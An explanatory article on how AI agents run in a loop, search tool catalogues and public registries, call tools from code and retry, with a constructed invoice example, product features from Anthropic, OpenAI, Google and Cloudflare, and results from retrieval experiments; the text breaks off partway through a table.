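# How AI agents plan, search for tools and libraries, write code and retry

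## What an agent loop is, with one run followed step by step

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the model chooses again, until the task is complete or something halts the run. A language model by itself only produces text, but an agent can also read files, search the web, run programs and send messages. Early agents had a few tools that their developers chose in advance. Many agents now make a plan and then search for the tools, ready-made code or documentation they need. They write a program that uses what they found, run it, and try again or change approach if it fails.

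Definitions of "agent" differ. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from language models by their contact with the outside world. A language model can explain how to book a flight, while an agent can go to the airline's website, fill in the forms and buy the ticket. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows by who decides the order of the steps. In a workflow, the model follows a path that a programmer wrote beforehand, while in an agent the model directs the process and picks the tools. Anthropic's distinction is more useful for questions of control, because a workflow touches only the systems its programmer named, whereas nobody can list beforehand everything an agent will touch if it is free to search.

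### The model and the harness

An agent has two parts, a large language model (LLM) and a harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula agentic LLM = LLM + harness. The model is a very large set of numbers, produced by training, that turns input text into output text and normally stays fixed while the agent works. The harness is ordinary software around the model. It assembles the model's input, reads its output, runs any action specified there, tracks the state of the task and enforces limits.

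The model cannot run anything. To use a tool it writes a short structured request, a tool call, which might look like this:

```
{"tool": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "ls invoices"}}
```

The harness recognises the format, runs the command and adds the output to the model's next input. A tool is a function that the harness will run on request. The model has access to it through a tool definition, which contains a name, a plain-language description and a list of parameters. Many tools rely on an API (application programming interface), the set of calls by which one program uses another program or an online service.

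All this text has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words), that a model can take in at once. The model itself carries nothing over from one step to the next, so the harness must hand back whatever the run has found out so far. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote this down for one of the first agents of the kind. At step t the model has the context

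c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

that is, every observation o and every action a up to that point, and it picks the next action according to π(a_t | c_t), a rule that assigns a probability to each action given that record. If nobody trims the record, it only grows. The output of each step becomes part of the input cost of the next, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, point out. Suppose a run starts with 5,000 tokens and every step adds 2,000. The tenth step then takes in 23,000 tokens, and the ten steps together take in 140,000, most of it text that the model has already processed. Every failed attempt lengthens the record too.

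An agent needs to search for two reasons. First, a model's knowledge stops where its training data stop, a weakness that Chen, Ye and Wang (2025) list as staleness in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*. Second, the model's context window has limited room. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Gorilla* that a single context could not hold descriptions of all the millions of changing APIs that future agents might use. Developers can instead keep the tool catalogue, meaning all the tools the agent could have, outside the context window and give the model a tool search that brings in only the definitions that match. Current products call this deferred loading, and some let the model call tools from code that it writes.

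### The loop in pseudocode

```
context = instructions + tool definitions + goal
plan    = model(context)

repeat, up to a limit on steps, time or money:
    action  = model(context + plan)       # search, or act
    result  = harness.run(action)         # may ask a person first
    context = context + action + result   # observe
    verdict = check(result, goal)

    goal reached            ->  stop and report
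    step worked             ->  next step of the plan
    step failed             ->  retry with a different action
    step keeps failing      ->  plan = model(context)
    nothing left to try     ->  stop and report the failure
```

The plan is only text. Yao and colleagues treat a written thought as an action that changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but is added to the record and so influences later steps. The branches at the bottom need not be lines of code either, because in many agents the model receives a failed result and its next output is a retry or a new plan.

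The loop's result depends heavily on `check`, which decides whether an attempt succeeded. The checker can be a test suite, a compiler (the program that translates source code and rejects it if it is malformed), a person, or a second model. In *Designing agentic loops*, the software developer Willison (2025) suggests thinking of coding agents as brute-force tools for finding solutions, and says the first condition for using them this way is a clear goal. If the check is poor, the agent will stop at the first answer that passes, even if it is wrong.

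Some agent loops also include a way to abandon a step or task. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent doing household tasks in a text game had to stop and reconsider if it repeated the same action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) moved its agent to another task after four failed rounds of code. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave the model a function it could call to give up, so it could stop when the available tools couldn't complete the task.

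### Forty invoices

The following run is a constructed example. The firm, the accounting service and the library in it do not exist.

A bookkeeper at a small firm has a folder of 40 PDF invoices from nine suppliers. She asks an agent to turn them into a spreadsheet and post the totals to the firm's accounting service. The folder is in the firm's code repository, next to some old scripts.

Before the first action, the model's context holds her request, general instructions from the harness's developer, and definitions of four tools for reading a file, running a command, searching the tool catalogue and searching the web. It also holds the text of AGENTS.md, the file where a repository's owners tell agents how to work in it. This firm wants amounts in euros and VAT in its own column. The context doesn't yet contain any invoices or any information about accounting tools. The model requests a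 listing of the folder, receives 40 file names, and opens one of the files. The result is mostly unreadable symbols, because a PDF usually stores its text in compressed form.

With that observation in the context, the model writes a five-line plan, which changes nothing outside the context. The plan is to find the accounting tool, find a way to read PDFs, extract the amounts, check the sums, and post the totals.

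Next it searches the tool catalogue for "accounting". The firm's administrator has put 300 tools there, for email, calendars, customer records and other uses. The accounting tools come from a server run by the accounting company. The administrator connected it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a server offer tools to any connected agent. The search returns three definitions, including `post_entry`, which takes an account, an amount and a date as parameters. The model's input now includes these three definitions but none of the other 297.

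The search for tools uses an old technique. Van Duijn and colleagues trace it to inverse document frequency, a weight from 1972 that makes rare words count for more. The weight is log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. If "accounting" occurs in 3 of the 300 definitions and "entry" in 30, then in a search for "accounting entry" the first word weighs ln(100), about 4.6, and the second ln(10), about 2.3. A tool whose developer wrote "bookkeeping" throughout scores nothing for either word, so many systems instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Researchers score such a search by its recall, the share of the tools needed for a task that it returned.

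The catalogue has nothing for the PDFs, so the model looks for public code. A library, or package, is reusable code that a program imports. Public registries store packages, including PyPI for the programming language Python and npm for JavaScript, and a program can usually install one by name alone. A web search adds several package names with one-line descriptions to the context, and the model picks `pagetext`. It could instead have written a name from memory, but that would have risked a package hallucination, which is the name of a package that does not exist. The harness installs the library in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts running code can reach. Code in this sandbox can reach the invoice folder and the registry but not the accounting service.

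The model writes a script of some thirty lines around a function `pagetext.read_table`, which occurs often in its training data. The harness runs the script, and this line joins the context:

```
AttributeError: module 'pagetext' has no attribute 'read_table'
```

The model has only this message to go on, and a misspelling or the wrong package would produce the same one. It could guess at similar names, but each guess would take a step. In this run it instead checks the library's version number, which is 4.1, and searches the documentation site. The page for version 4 lists `read_table` as removed and gives a replacement. The repair works only if the model follows that page over the pattern it learned in training. Patil and colleagues trained their model for this situation. When they changed the documentation it received to give an image model a newer component, the call it wrote changed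 to match.

The corrected script fills 40 rows. The model then writes a test that checks whether the lines and VAT of each invoice add up to the printed total, and the result, "40 passed", is added to the context. This is evidence that the script works, but the test checks only whether the amounts add up. If a supplier sent the same invoice twice under two file names, both copies would pass. And because the model wrote both the script and the test, the same misunderstanding can affect both.

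Finally, the model writes nine calls to `post_entry`, one per supplier. The administrator has marked that tool as needing approval, so the harness shows the bookkeeper the nine accounts and sums, and runs the calls only after she agrees. The service returns nine entry numbers, and the model writes a closing message with no tool call, which the harness treats as the end of the run. The harness's own code enforced the pause for approval. If the firm had put the rule only in AGENTS.md, it would have been text in the context, and the pause would have depended on the model following it.

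### Three places to search

The agent looked in three places, each containing material from different people. The first was the firm's own files. The bookkeeper and her colleagues chose what went into the folder, but suppliers wrote the invoices in it. Once the script prints a line from a supplier's PDF, that line is in the same context as the bookkeeper's request, and the model receives both as text.

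The second was the tool catalogue. The administrator chose every entry in it, or at least every server, but the accounting company wrote the definitions and runs the machine that supplies them. An agent's owner therefore has some control over which tools the agent can find, but less over their descriptions.

The third place is the open sources, which include registries, documentation sites and the rest of the web. No one at the firm chose what is there. Almost anyone can publish there, and a search engine's ranking largely determines what the model sees first. An agent needs only one entry in the catalogue, web search, to reach these sources.

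Two early research projects discarded most of the tools they found before testing search on the rest. Qin and colleagues gathered 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, an API marketplace, and kept 16,464 after removing those that were unreliable or did not work. Patil and colleagues started with Hugging Face, which then hosted about 203,681 machine-learning models, many with poor documentation or none, and kept 925. An agent that searches an open registry doesn't have this filtering done beforehand, so scores from a cleaned catalogue probably overstate how well it would perform.

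### Where the design came from

The loop in roughly its present form goes back to ReAct in October 2022. Yao and colleagues took an already trained model, Google's PaLM-540B, put a few worked examples in its input, and let it alternate thoughts with three actions on Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a string in it, and finish with an answer. On checking factual claims, the agent scored 60.9 per cent against 56.3 for the same model reasoning without any actions, but on questions that need several pages it scored 27.4 against 29.4. In a sample of its wrong answers that they checked by hand, 47 per cent came from faulty reasoning, including runs stuck in repetition, and 23 per cent came from searches that returned nothing useful. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes their claims about what the thoughts do. In its tests, several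 GPT models did better when the reasoning was not interleaved with the actions, and weak or irrelevant guidance did them no harm. That result counts against one explanation of ReAct's gains, but not against the cycle of acting and observing itself.

During 2023 other groups added most of the remaining parts. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to decide when to call one of five tools, including a calculator and a calendar. The model inserted trial calls into ordinary text, and the researchers kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict by a set margin. In tests they allowed only one call per input, to stop the model from calling tools endlessly, so Toolformer did not run in a loop. Gorilla added a search through documentation for 1,645 API calls, and showed early on how much a bad search can hurt accuracy. On requests for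 Hugging Face models, a version without search wrote the right call 72 per cent of the time. The version that Patil and colleagues had trained to read documentation reached 91 per cent when they gave it the correct page, but 17 per cent when a keyword search picked the page. ToolLLM covered about ten times as many APIs and trained a retriever to pick candidates from them. It also let the model back out of a failed path and try another, whereas ReAct follows a single path to its end.

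Reflexion and Voyager let an agent use what it learned in earlier attempts. In Reflexion, one model acts, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model writes a short account of what went wrong, which is added to the context for the next attempt. Shinn and colleagues' agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks this way over repeated trials. Wang and colleagues' Voyager plays Minecraft by writing programs. Each round, it receives messages from the game, error messages and an assessment from a second copy of the model. It stores programs that work in a searchable library, each with a description of what it does. For a new task, it retrieves the five closest programs and builds on them. In a new Minecraft world, each of four unfamiliar tasks took an average of 18 to 21 rounds with the library and 26 to 36 without it. Each task was attempted only three times, so the size of that gain is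 uncertain.

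## How current products let agents find and call tools

By late 2025, tool search had moved from research prototypes into products. That November, Anthropic released three features for developers who build agents on its Claude models: a search over tool definitions, a way for the model to call tools from code it writes, and a way for developers to add sample calls to a tool's definition. OpenAI now also offers tool search and lets its models call tools from code. Cloudflare, which provides network and security services for websites, has made its whole API available through two tools.

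### The cost of loading every definition

Without tool search, every tool definition is loaded into the model's context before the user's request arrives. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the sizes of these definitions for a setup with five MCP servers. The last column gives the average size per tool.

| Server | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
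|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code hosting) | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack (messaging) | 11 | 21,000 | 1,910 |
| Sentry (error tracking) | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana (dashboards) | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk (log analysis) | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All five | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

At 950 tokens each, the definitions of 1,000 tools would take about 950,000 tokens. Google's Gemini 4 Neon model, released in November 2026, has a limit of 1,048,576 tokens for input and output together (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026), so the definitions alone would fill about nine tenths of it. However, the average depends heavily on how wordy the definitions are. Anthropic says in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, that 50 tools take 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. At that rate, 1,000 tools would take 200,000 to 400,000.

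A long tool list also makes the model choose worse. The failures Anthropic reports most often are picking the wrong tool and filling in the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that accuracy starts to fall at 30 to 50 tools. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* gives a lower rule of thumb, recommending at most 10 to 20 active tools.

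### Tool search step by step

The firm in the invoice example had 300 tools in its catalogue. At 950 tokens each they would take 285,000 tokens, while the three definitions that the search returned take fewer than 3,000. In Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the documentation of the feature, such a search has five steps:

1. The developer sends Anthropic's service all the tool definitions and marks most of them with `defer_loading: true`.
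2. The service withholds the marked definitions. The model gets the search tool and whatever the developer left unmarked, ideally the three to five tools it uses most.
3. When the model needs something else, it writes a query.
4. The service compares the query with the names, descriptions and parameters of the deferred tools and returns three to five references. A reference is little more than a tool's name.
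5. The service expands each reference into the full definition, and the model can now call the tool.

The new tool definitions go into the conversation at the point of the search, so the beginning of the context doesn't change. This saves money because the service can reuse its earlier processing of that beginning (prompt caching).

The search also covers only tools that the developer has defined. The developer must supply a definition for every tool a search could return, up to a maximum of 10,000, and the service rejects any request that refers to a tool without one. An agent with only this kind of search therefore cannot find a tool that nobody listed, although the operator of a listed MCP server may still change the server's tools while the agent is running.

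Anthropic offers two ways to match tools. In the first, the model writes a regular expression (regex), a pattern for matching text. For example, `get_.*_data` finds both `get_user_data` and `get_weather_data`. Regex matching is exact, so it is predictable but easy to get wrong. It is case-sensitive by default, so a search for "slack" misses a description that contains only "Slack".

The second way takes a query in ordinary words and ranks the tools with BM25, a standard formula in search engines. It builds on inverse document frequency. In its usual form, the score of a definition is a sum over the words of the query:

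score = Σ idf(w) · f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b·L/L_avg))

Here idf(w) is the word's rarity weight, f is how often the word occurs in the definition, L is the definition's length, L_avg is the average length in the catalogue, and k and b are constants. With k = 1.2 and a definition of average length, a word that occurs once adds idf(w) to the score, a word that occurs twice adds 1.375 times idf(w), and further repeats never raise this above 2.2 times idf(w). Long definitions score slightly lower because they are more likely to contain a given word by chance.

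A developer can also match synonyms by writing a search that uses embeddings and returns references to the matching tools. Keetay (2025), in *Tool search with embeddings*, a tutorial on Anthropic's developer site, builds one for eight tools, four about weather and places and four about finance. A small model turns each tool's name, description and parameters into a list of 384 numbers, and does the same with the query. The program then computes the cosine similarity between the query's list and each tool's list, which is close to 1 for texts with very similar meanings. For the query "I need to check the weather", the best matches are `get_weather` (0.560), `get_forecast` (0.508) and `get_air_quality` (0.401).

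For "stock market data", the program again returns three tools, and the third is a compound interest calculator with a score of 0.244. Keetay's search has no minimum score, so it always returns the full number of results. If the catalogue has no suitable tool, a regex search can return nothing, but Keetay's search still returns the highest-scoring tools, and the model has to determine that none of them fits.

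All three methods depend on what the tool's developer wrote. Anthropic advises naming a tool `search_slack_messages` rather than `query_slack` because more requests will match it. It also advises putting likely keywords in the description, and suggests listing the categories of available tools in the model's general instructions so the model doesn't have to guess that there is something to search for.

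Tool search is now on by default in the Agent SDK. The exceptions are mostly technical, such as older models and Claude deployments that Microsoft hosts on Azure. Basic tools for reading and editing files and running commands stay loaded. Developers can also set a threshold so that search turns on only when the deferrable tool definitions would fill a certain share of the context window, such as 5 per cent. With fewer than about ten tools, loading everything is usually faster because each search requires an extra exchange with the model.

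When a conversation grows too long, the SDK compacts it by condensing older messages, which also removes the tools the model found in those messages. The model has to search again the next time it needs them. The set of tools available to the model can therefore shrink as well as grow during a long task, even if the catalogue stays the same.

### OpenAI's and Google's equivalents

OpenAI supports tool search in its main programming interface from GPT-5.4 onwards, and uses the same `defer_loading` mark. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, if a developer defers a single function, the model still receives its name and description at the start, and only the parameters are loaded later. Putting functions into groups, which OpenAI calls namespaces, saves more context because the model starts with only one name and one description for the whole group, and loads functions from it when it needs them.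 OpenAI trained its models mainly on searching groups and MCP servers, and recommends fewer than ten functions per group. A catalogue of 1,000 functions in groups of nine would leave 112 group descriptions in the context, and a poor description could keep the model from finding any of the functions in that group.

OpenAI can search the tools that the developer declared, or the developer's own program can do the search. The developer's program may return tools that were not in the original request. This suits a company whose tools differ by customer or project, but it means the set of available tools is no longer fixed in advance. OpenAI calls this an advanced pattern and tells developers to check the returned definitions and expose only those they trust.

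OpenAI's products did not all get deferred tool loading at the same time. At the end of March, Vaughan (2026) reported in *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* that OpenAI's command-line coding agent still loaded general MCP tool definitions at the start, and that users had asked for deferral. OpenAI's newer Agents API, a service for running whole agents, defers MCP tools automatically where the model supports it. Ordinary functions there still load at the start unless the developer marks them for deferral.

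Google leaves more of the selection to the developer. It suggests choosing tools dynamically, based on the conversation, when there are many. Google Cloud's list of capabilities for Gemini 4 Neon includes function calling, code execution and several kinds of web search, but not tool search. Developers can add tool search with a framework. Pydantic's *Tool Search* describes one that uses the built-in search on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and its own search function on other models.

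### Calling tools from code

Tool search shortens the list of tools but not the results they return. If every result goes into the context, a few large ones can leave too little room for the rest of the task. Anthropic gives the example of a manager asking which team members went over their travel budget in the third quarter.

The agent has three tools. One lists the team, one returns a person's expenses for a quarter, and one gives the budget for a level of seniority. The team has 20 people, each with 50 to 100 expense lines. If the model calls the tools directly, it requests the list, then 20 sets of expenses, then the budgets. By Anthropic's count, this puts over 2,000 lines of flights, hotels and meals into the context. The model then has to add them up by producing text, which is unreliable.

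With calls from code, the model writes a short program instead. In outline:

```
for each person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    spent = sum of get_expenses(person, "Q3")
    limit = travel limit from get_budget_by_level(person's level)
    if spent > limit:
        print person, spent, limit
```

The program runs in a sandbox. Whenever it reaches a tool call, it pauses while the developer's application runs the tool and returns the result to the program, not the model. Only the lines the program prints enter the model's context, and in this example they name two or three people. Anthropic gives the size of the expense data as 50 KB in one place and 200 KB in another, compared with 1 KB for the answer, so the example is best read as an illustration.

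The program also saves turns. Anthropic counts one model run for every direct call, so making 20 calls in one program avoids at least 19 runs. This slightly overstates the saving, because current models can make several independent calls in one turn, as Google documents for Gemini. The 20 expense requests are independent, so a model could make them together, but all their results would still enter the context.

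This saving can make errors harder for the model to detect. Anthropic's sample program adds up everything the expense tool returns and compares the sum with the travel limit. If the tool also returned a laptop purchase, the program would count it as travel. A model that reads the individual expenses might detect the error, but a model that receives only three names and three totals can't. Anthropic therefore advises against the method when the model should see and reason about the intermediate results.

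OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* similarly recommends code for filtering, joining and totalling, and direct calls when each result should shape the next decision. It also recommends direct calls by default for anything that writes data or needs approval, so that it stays clear what someone authorised. In the invoice run, a program would add up the VAT, but the agent would make the nine `post_entry` calls directly so the harness could show them to the bookkeeper one by one. If a program does call an MCP tool that needs approval, the program pauses until someone approves the call.

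OpenAI runs these JavaScript programs in a fresh, isolated environment each time. They cannot install packages, open their own network connections, start other programs or keep anything for the next run. They can reach outside the environment only through tools the developer enabled, and the developer decides for each tool whether the model may call it directly, from a program, or both. A running program cannot search for tools either, so the model has to find and load them before starting the program. The agent has far less freedom here than in the sandbox of the invoice example, where it could install a library from a public registry.

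The idea is older than these products. Voyager already acted by writing programs, and in 2024 a research system called CodeAct made Python the general format for an agent's actions, in place of one structured call at a time. Anthropic credits more recent engineering work, Joel Pobar's LLMVM and Cloudflare's Code Mode.

### A whole API behind two tools

Cloudflare first used Code Mode to let a model write programs that call functions described to it, then applied the same approach to finding functions. Its API has over 2,500 endpoints, which are separate addresses for operations such as listing or changing firewall rules. Carey calculates in *Code Mode*, a post on Cloudflare's engineering blog, that providing one tool per endpoint would take 1.17 million tokens. Cloudflare's server instead offers two tools, `search` and `execute`, which together take about 1,000 tokens however many endpoints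 the company adds.

The `search` and `execute` tools both accept JavaScript. The code in a `search` call runs over a machine-readable description of the whole API and returns whatever it selects, while the description stays in the sandbox. The code in an `execute` call sends requests to the API itself.

Carey describes a user asking an agent to protect a web server from DDoS attacks, which flood a server with traffic. The agent reads Cloudflare's documentation and learns that it needs the DDoS rules and the web application firewall. It writes a filter that finds ten endpoints whose addresses contain the matching terms. A second search inspects one of them and returns the exact names of the rule categories. The agent then uses `execute` to list the rules already in force, finds that managed protection exists in both categories, and fetches the details of each. Carey counts four tool calls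 in total. The published code only reads settings, so changing the protection would take more calls.

The model writes its own search here, so it can combine conditions that a fixed search function would not support. It also needs the right search terms. In Carey's example, the agent could filter for "rulesets" only because it had searched and read the documentation before searching the API.

Carey compares the design with the alternatives. Tool search needs a search function that somebody maintains and evaluates, and every match still uses tokens. An agent can also discover functions through command-line programs, which print their own help text, but then it needs a shell, which exposes much more to an attacker than a small sandbox does. Running Code Mode on the agent's side requires every agent to ship with a secure sandbox. The comparison is not neutral, because Cloudflare sells the platform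 its own version runs on, but Carey concedes that token use stays fixed only for one API and that each further MCP server adds its own definitions. Cloudflare addresses this with a gateway that puts several servers behind the same pair of tools.

Using two tools for everything also changes where an owner can set limits. The administrator in the invoice example could require approval for `post_entry` by name. But `execute` can both read a setting and delete it, so a rule attached to the tool's name would block every action or none. The owner has to set limits through the account's permissions instead. Cloudflare's server asks the user to choose those permissions when connecting and limits the agent to them. The generated program never holds the password or key. According to Cloudflare, the program receives a function for making requests, and the host adds the credentials outside the sandbox.

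### Skills, plan modes and to-do lists

Deferred loading works for instructions as well as for tools. A skill is a folder containing a text file that explains how to do one kind of job, and often scripts as well. At the start, the context holds only the skill's name and a short description, and the model opens the full text when it seems relevant to the task. An instruction file such as AGENTS.md normally goes into the context in full. The invoice firm might keep its rule about euros in AGENTS.md, because the rule applies to every task, and put a page on correcting a wrongly posted invoice into a skill. If the model fails to recognise that the skill applies, it will work without those instructions.

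Skills have spread beyond coding agents. Carey's agent might have looked up DDoS protection in a skill from Cloudflare, among other places. Google's *Interactions API* describes agents that Google runs in a remote Linux sandbox, where they can execute code, browse the web and manage files. Developers can define their own versions of these agents with instructions, skills and data sources.

Plan modes and to-do lists are features of the harness. In the plan mode of a coding agent such as Claude Code, the model reads and searches, writes a plan, and is supposed to change nothing until the user accepts it. As with the approval for `post_entry`, this rule is enforced only if the harness refuses to run edits before the user accepts the plan.

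The model uses a tool to write its steps in a to-do list and marks them off as it works. Each update puts a current copy of the list in the context near the latest results, instead of thousands of tokens back. The user can also watch the list and may catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. A to-do list doesn't guarantee a good plan, and experiments are needed to show whether planning improves results.

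### What the developers measured

Anthropic published these results from its own tests with the November 2025 release:

| Feature | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool search | Accuracy on MCP tests, Opus 4 | 49% | 74% |
| Tool search | Accuracy on MCP tests, Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| Calls from code | Average tokens on complex research tasks | 43,588 | 27,297 |
| Calls from code | Accuracy on internal knowledge retrieval | 25.6% | 28.5% |
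| Calls from code | Accuracy on the "GIA" benchmarks | 46.5% | 51.2% |
| Sample calls | Accuracy on complex parameters | 72% | 90% |

Tool search raised accuracy by 25 points for Opus 4, the weaker model, and by 8.6 points for Opus 4.5. The relative gap is smaller, because the search removed about half of Opus 4's errors and two fifths of Opus 4.5's. Opus 4.5 with every tool definition loaded still beat Opus 4 with tool search, so on these tests a better model helped slightly more than a better way of presenting the tools. The benefit of tool search may have shrunk further with newer models. Anthropic's published accuracy figures stop at Opus 4.5, and by November 2026 Google Cloud was already offering Claude Fable 5.2.

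Calling tools from code reduced measured token use by 37 per cent. This is a much smaller reduction than in the travel-budget example, where the data shrank from 200 KB to 1 KB, presumably because most research tasks have fewer results that a program can reduce to something as short as three names. The accuracy gains, of 2.9 and 4.7 points, are also modest, and Anthropic doesn't report the number of tasks or repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much of the gains is due to chance.

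The figures for tokens saved by tool search need similar care. Anthropic claims a reduction of 85 per cent, but in its example the context shrinks from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700, which is 89 per cent. Both figures count the tokens used to make the tools available, before the work has produced much text. According to Vaughan, OpenAI found a smaller reduction of 47 per cent, with no loss of accuracy, when it ran 250 tasks from Scale's MCP Atlas benchmark with all 36 servers switched on. Anthropic had reported a large gain in accuracy. The models and tasks differed, so the results can both be right, but developers can't count on tool search to make an agent more accurate.

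Developers also cannot combine the gains from all three of Anthropic's features. Anthropic presented the features as complementary, but its documentation says tool search cannot be used with sample calls. A developer with a large tool catalogue and complicated parameters therefore has to choose between the two.

The companies ran all of these tests on their own products. Anthropic did not publish the tasks behind its accuracy figures, the size of the catalogues or the wording of the tool definitions, and its engineers may well have written those definitions with the search in mind. None of the figures measures recall, so a failed task could mean that the search missed the right tool or that the model misused it. Only independent tests of retrieval can separate the two. OpenAI tells developers to start with direct calls as a baseline and compare both methods on their own tasks, measuring correctness,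 retries and unwanted side effects as well as tokens.

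## Experiments on finding the right tools in a large catalogue

Researchers test tool search separately from the rest of the agent to measure how often it misses tools the agent needs. For each request in a test set, they list the tools it needs from a catalogue and count how many of those tools the search returns. Much of this work uses two public test sets: ToolBench, from Qin and colleagues' ToolLLM project, and ToolRet, from 2025, which combines 7,961 requests and 44,453 tools from earlier collections.

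### Retrieval by similarity

Most of these experiments search with embeddings, as in Keetay's tutorial. The search turns the request into a vector, or list of numbers, and returns the k tools whose descriptions have the closest vectors. Closeness usually means cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the request's vector and d is the description's. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. The request's vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the vectors for two tools' descriptions are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, which is 0.96 for the first tool and 0.36 for the second.

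Besides recall, researchers measure precision, the share of the returned tools that the task needed. If a task needs four tools and the search returns five, including three of those four, recall is 3/4 and precision is 3/5. Raising k, the number of tools returned, never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision and fills more of the context window. Completeness is one if the search returned every tool the request needs and zero otherwise, so the search in this example would score zero.

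### Search first or plan first

A user's description of what they want may share few words with a developer's description of the function that does it. At Apple, Zhang, Surana and colleagues tested whether a model can overcome this mismatch by planning before it searches (*Plan or Retrieve First?*, 2026).

They call the usual method retrieve-then-plan. The search compares the request q with the documentation d_t of every tool t in the catalogue T, and the model plans with the k best matches:

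R(q) = TopK_{t∈T} sim(q, d_t)

In plan-then-retrieve, the model first reads the request without seeing any tools and writes down imaginary ones that would do the job. Each of these stubs has a made-up function name and a reason for needing it. The search then compares the set of stubs S(q) with the catalogue, and a tool's score is its similarity to the stub it matches best:

R(q) = TopK_{t∈T} max_{s∈S(q)} sim(s, d_t)

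An invented name does no harm here, because the harness uses it only as a search query and never tries to call it.

The catalogue held 46,984 APIs from ToolBench, nearly three times the 16,464 that Qin and colleagues kept after cleaning. One entry is named "Testing out Sharing w/ Rachael". The 500 requests fall into three groups. A ToolBench "tool" is a service with several APIs, so even the single-tool requests needed 5.2 APIs on average. Requests for several tools in one category needed 6.5. With five results per request, the scores were:

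| Requests | Recall, search first | Recall, plan first | Precision, search first | Precision, plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool (200) | 0.372 | 0.289 | 0.274 | 0.209 |
| Several tools, one category (200) | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.167 | 0.204 |
| Several tools, different categories (100) | 0.160 | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.144 |

Searching first worked better for finding one tool, while planning first worked better for finding several tools in one category. Both results held when gpt-oss-120b replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash. The small difference in the last row could be due to chance, and it reversed with gpt-oss-120b.

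Two of the requests show why the order matters. One asks for the latest news about crime in Germany, and the catalogue has an API named "German Police and Crime News Live". A direct search found it because the request contains nearly the same words. The model's stub, `news_article_search_api`, left out both Germany and crime, and searching with it missed the API. The other request, for a trip to London, involves hotels, information about an IP address, and currency. The direct search used a single vector for the whole request, which landed near hotel listings, and found none of the needed APIs. The model wrote a separate stub for each part, and searching with those found half of the needed APIs.

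Planning first may do better partly because it searches more widely. The model wrote about 2.4 stubs for each one-category request, so the search covered about 12 candidates before keeping five. Zhang and colleagues found that a direct search returning ten tools reached a recall of 0.186 on these requests, almost the same as planning first with five. A developer could get the same recall without the extra model call, but would put twice as many definitions into the context. Writing the stubs increased token use by 75 to 104 per cent, or roughly 170 to 230 tokens per request, and made the user wait for another model run. Five more definitions could easily use more tokens than that, since a typical definition takes 200 to 400 according to Anthropic's documentation.

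The search largely determined the plan, since in at least 96 per cent of cases the APIs the model chose were among those it had received. When the search found none of the APIs that a one-category request needed, the model declined to choose any in 47 per cent of cases after a direct search, but in only 27 per cent after planning first. The researchers suggest that stubs bring back wrong tools that look plausible. A minimum similarity score would not filter these out, because on single-tool requests, stubs that led to a correct API had an average similarity of 0.874 with it, and stubs that led to a wrong one averaged 0.872.

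These numbers measure only search. The researchers did not execute any APIs or check parameters or answers. They compared the results with the APIs in ToolBench's reference solutions, so an equally good alternative counted as a miss. With five results, even a perfect search would reach a recall of only about 0.77 on a typical one-category request, which has 6.5 reference APIs. This limit explains only part of the low scores, because recall on those requests was still below 0.3 with 20 results.

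Catalogue size affected recall more than the choice of method did. For single-tool requests, direct search had a recall of 0.646 with 1,000 APIs and about 0.37 with the full catalogue. For one-category requests, recall with planning first fell from 0.366 to 0.185. For each kind of request, the same method did better at every catalogue size.

### When one missing tool is enough to fail

A search with high recall can still leave many tasks without a tool they need. Suppose each task needs five tools and the search finds each tool with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It would find all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so about two tasks in five would lack at least one tool. Real misses are not independent. At the same recall, the share of tasks with all five tools could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if every incomplete set lacked exactly one tool, to 90 per cent, if every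 incomplete set lacked all five.

Measured gaps are also large. Hong, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Are Not Islands*, cite a trained search model that had a recall of 68.6 per cent on ToolBench with three results, but returned the complete set for only 39.7 per cent of requests. They explain the problem with a traveller who is flying from Chicago to Tokyo and wants flights, a hotel, the weather and a currency conversion. A similarity search gives these scores:

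| Tool | Score | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | 0.92 | yes |
| CheapFlight | 0.89 | no |
| FlightTracker | 0.87 | no |
| Hotel | 0.80 | yes |
| Weather | 0.55 | yes |
| Currency | 0.32 | yes |

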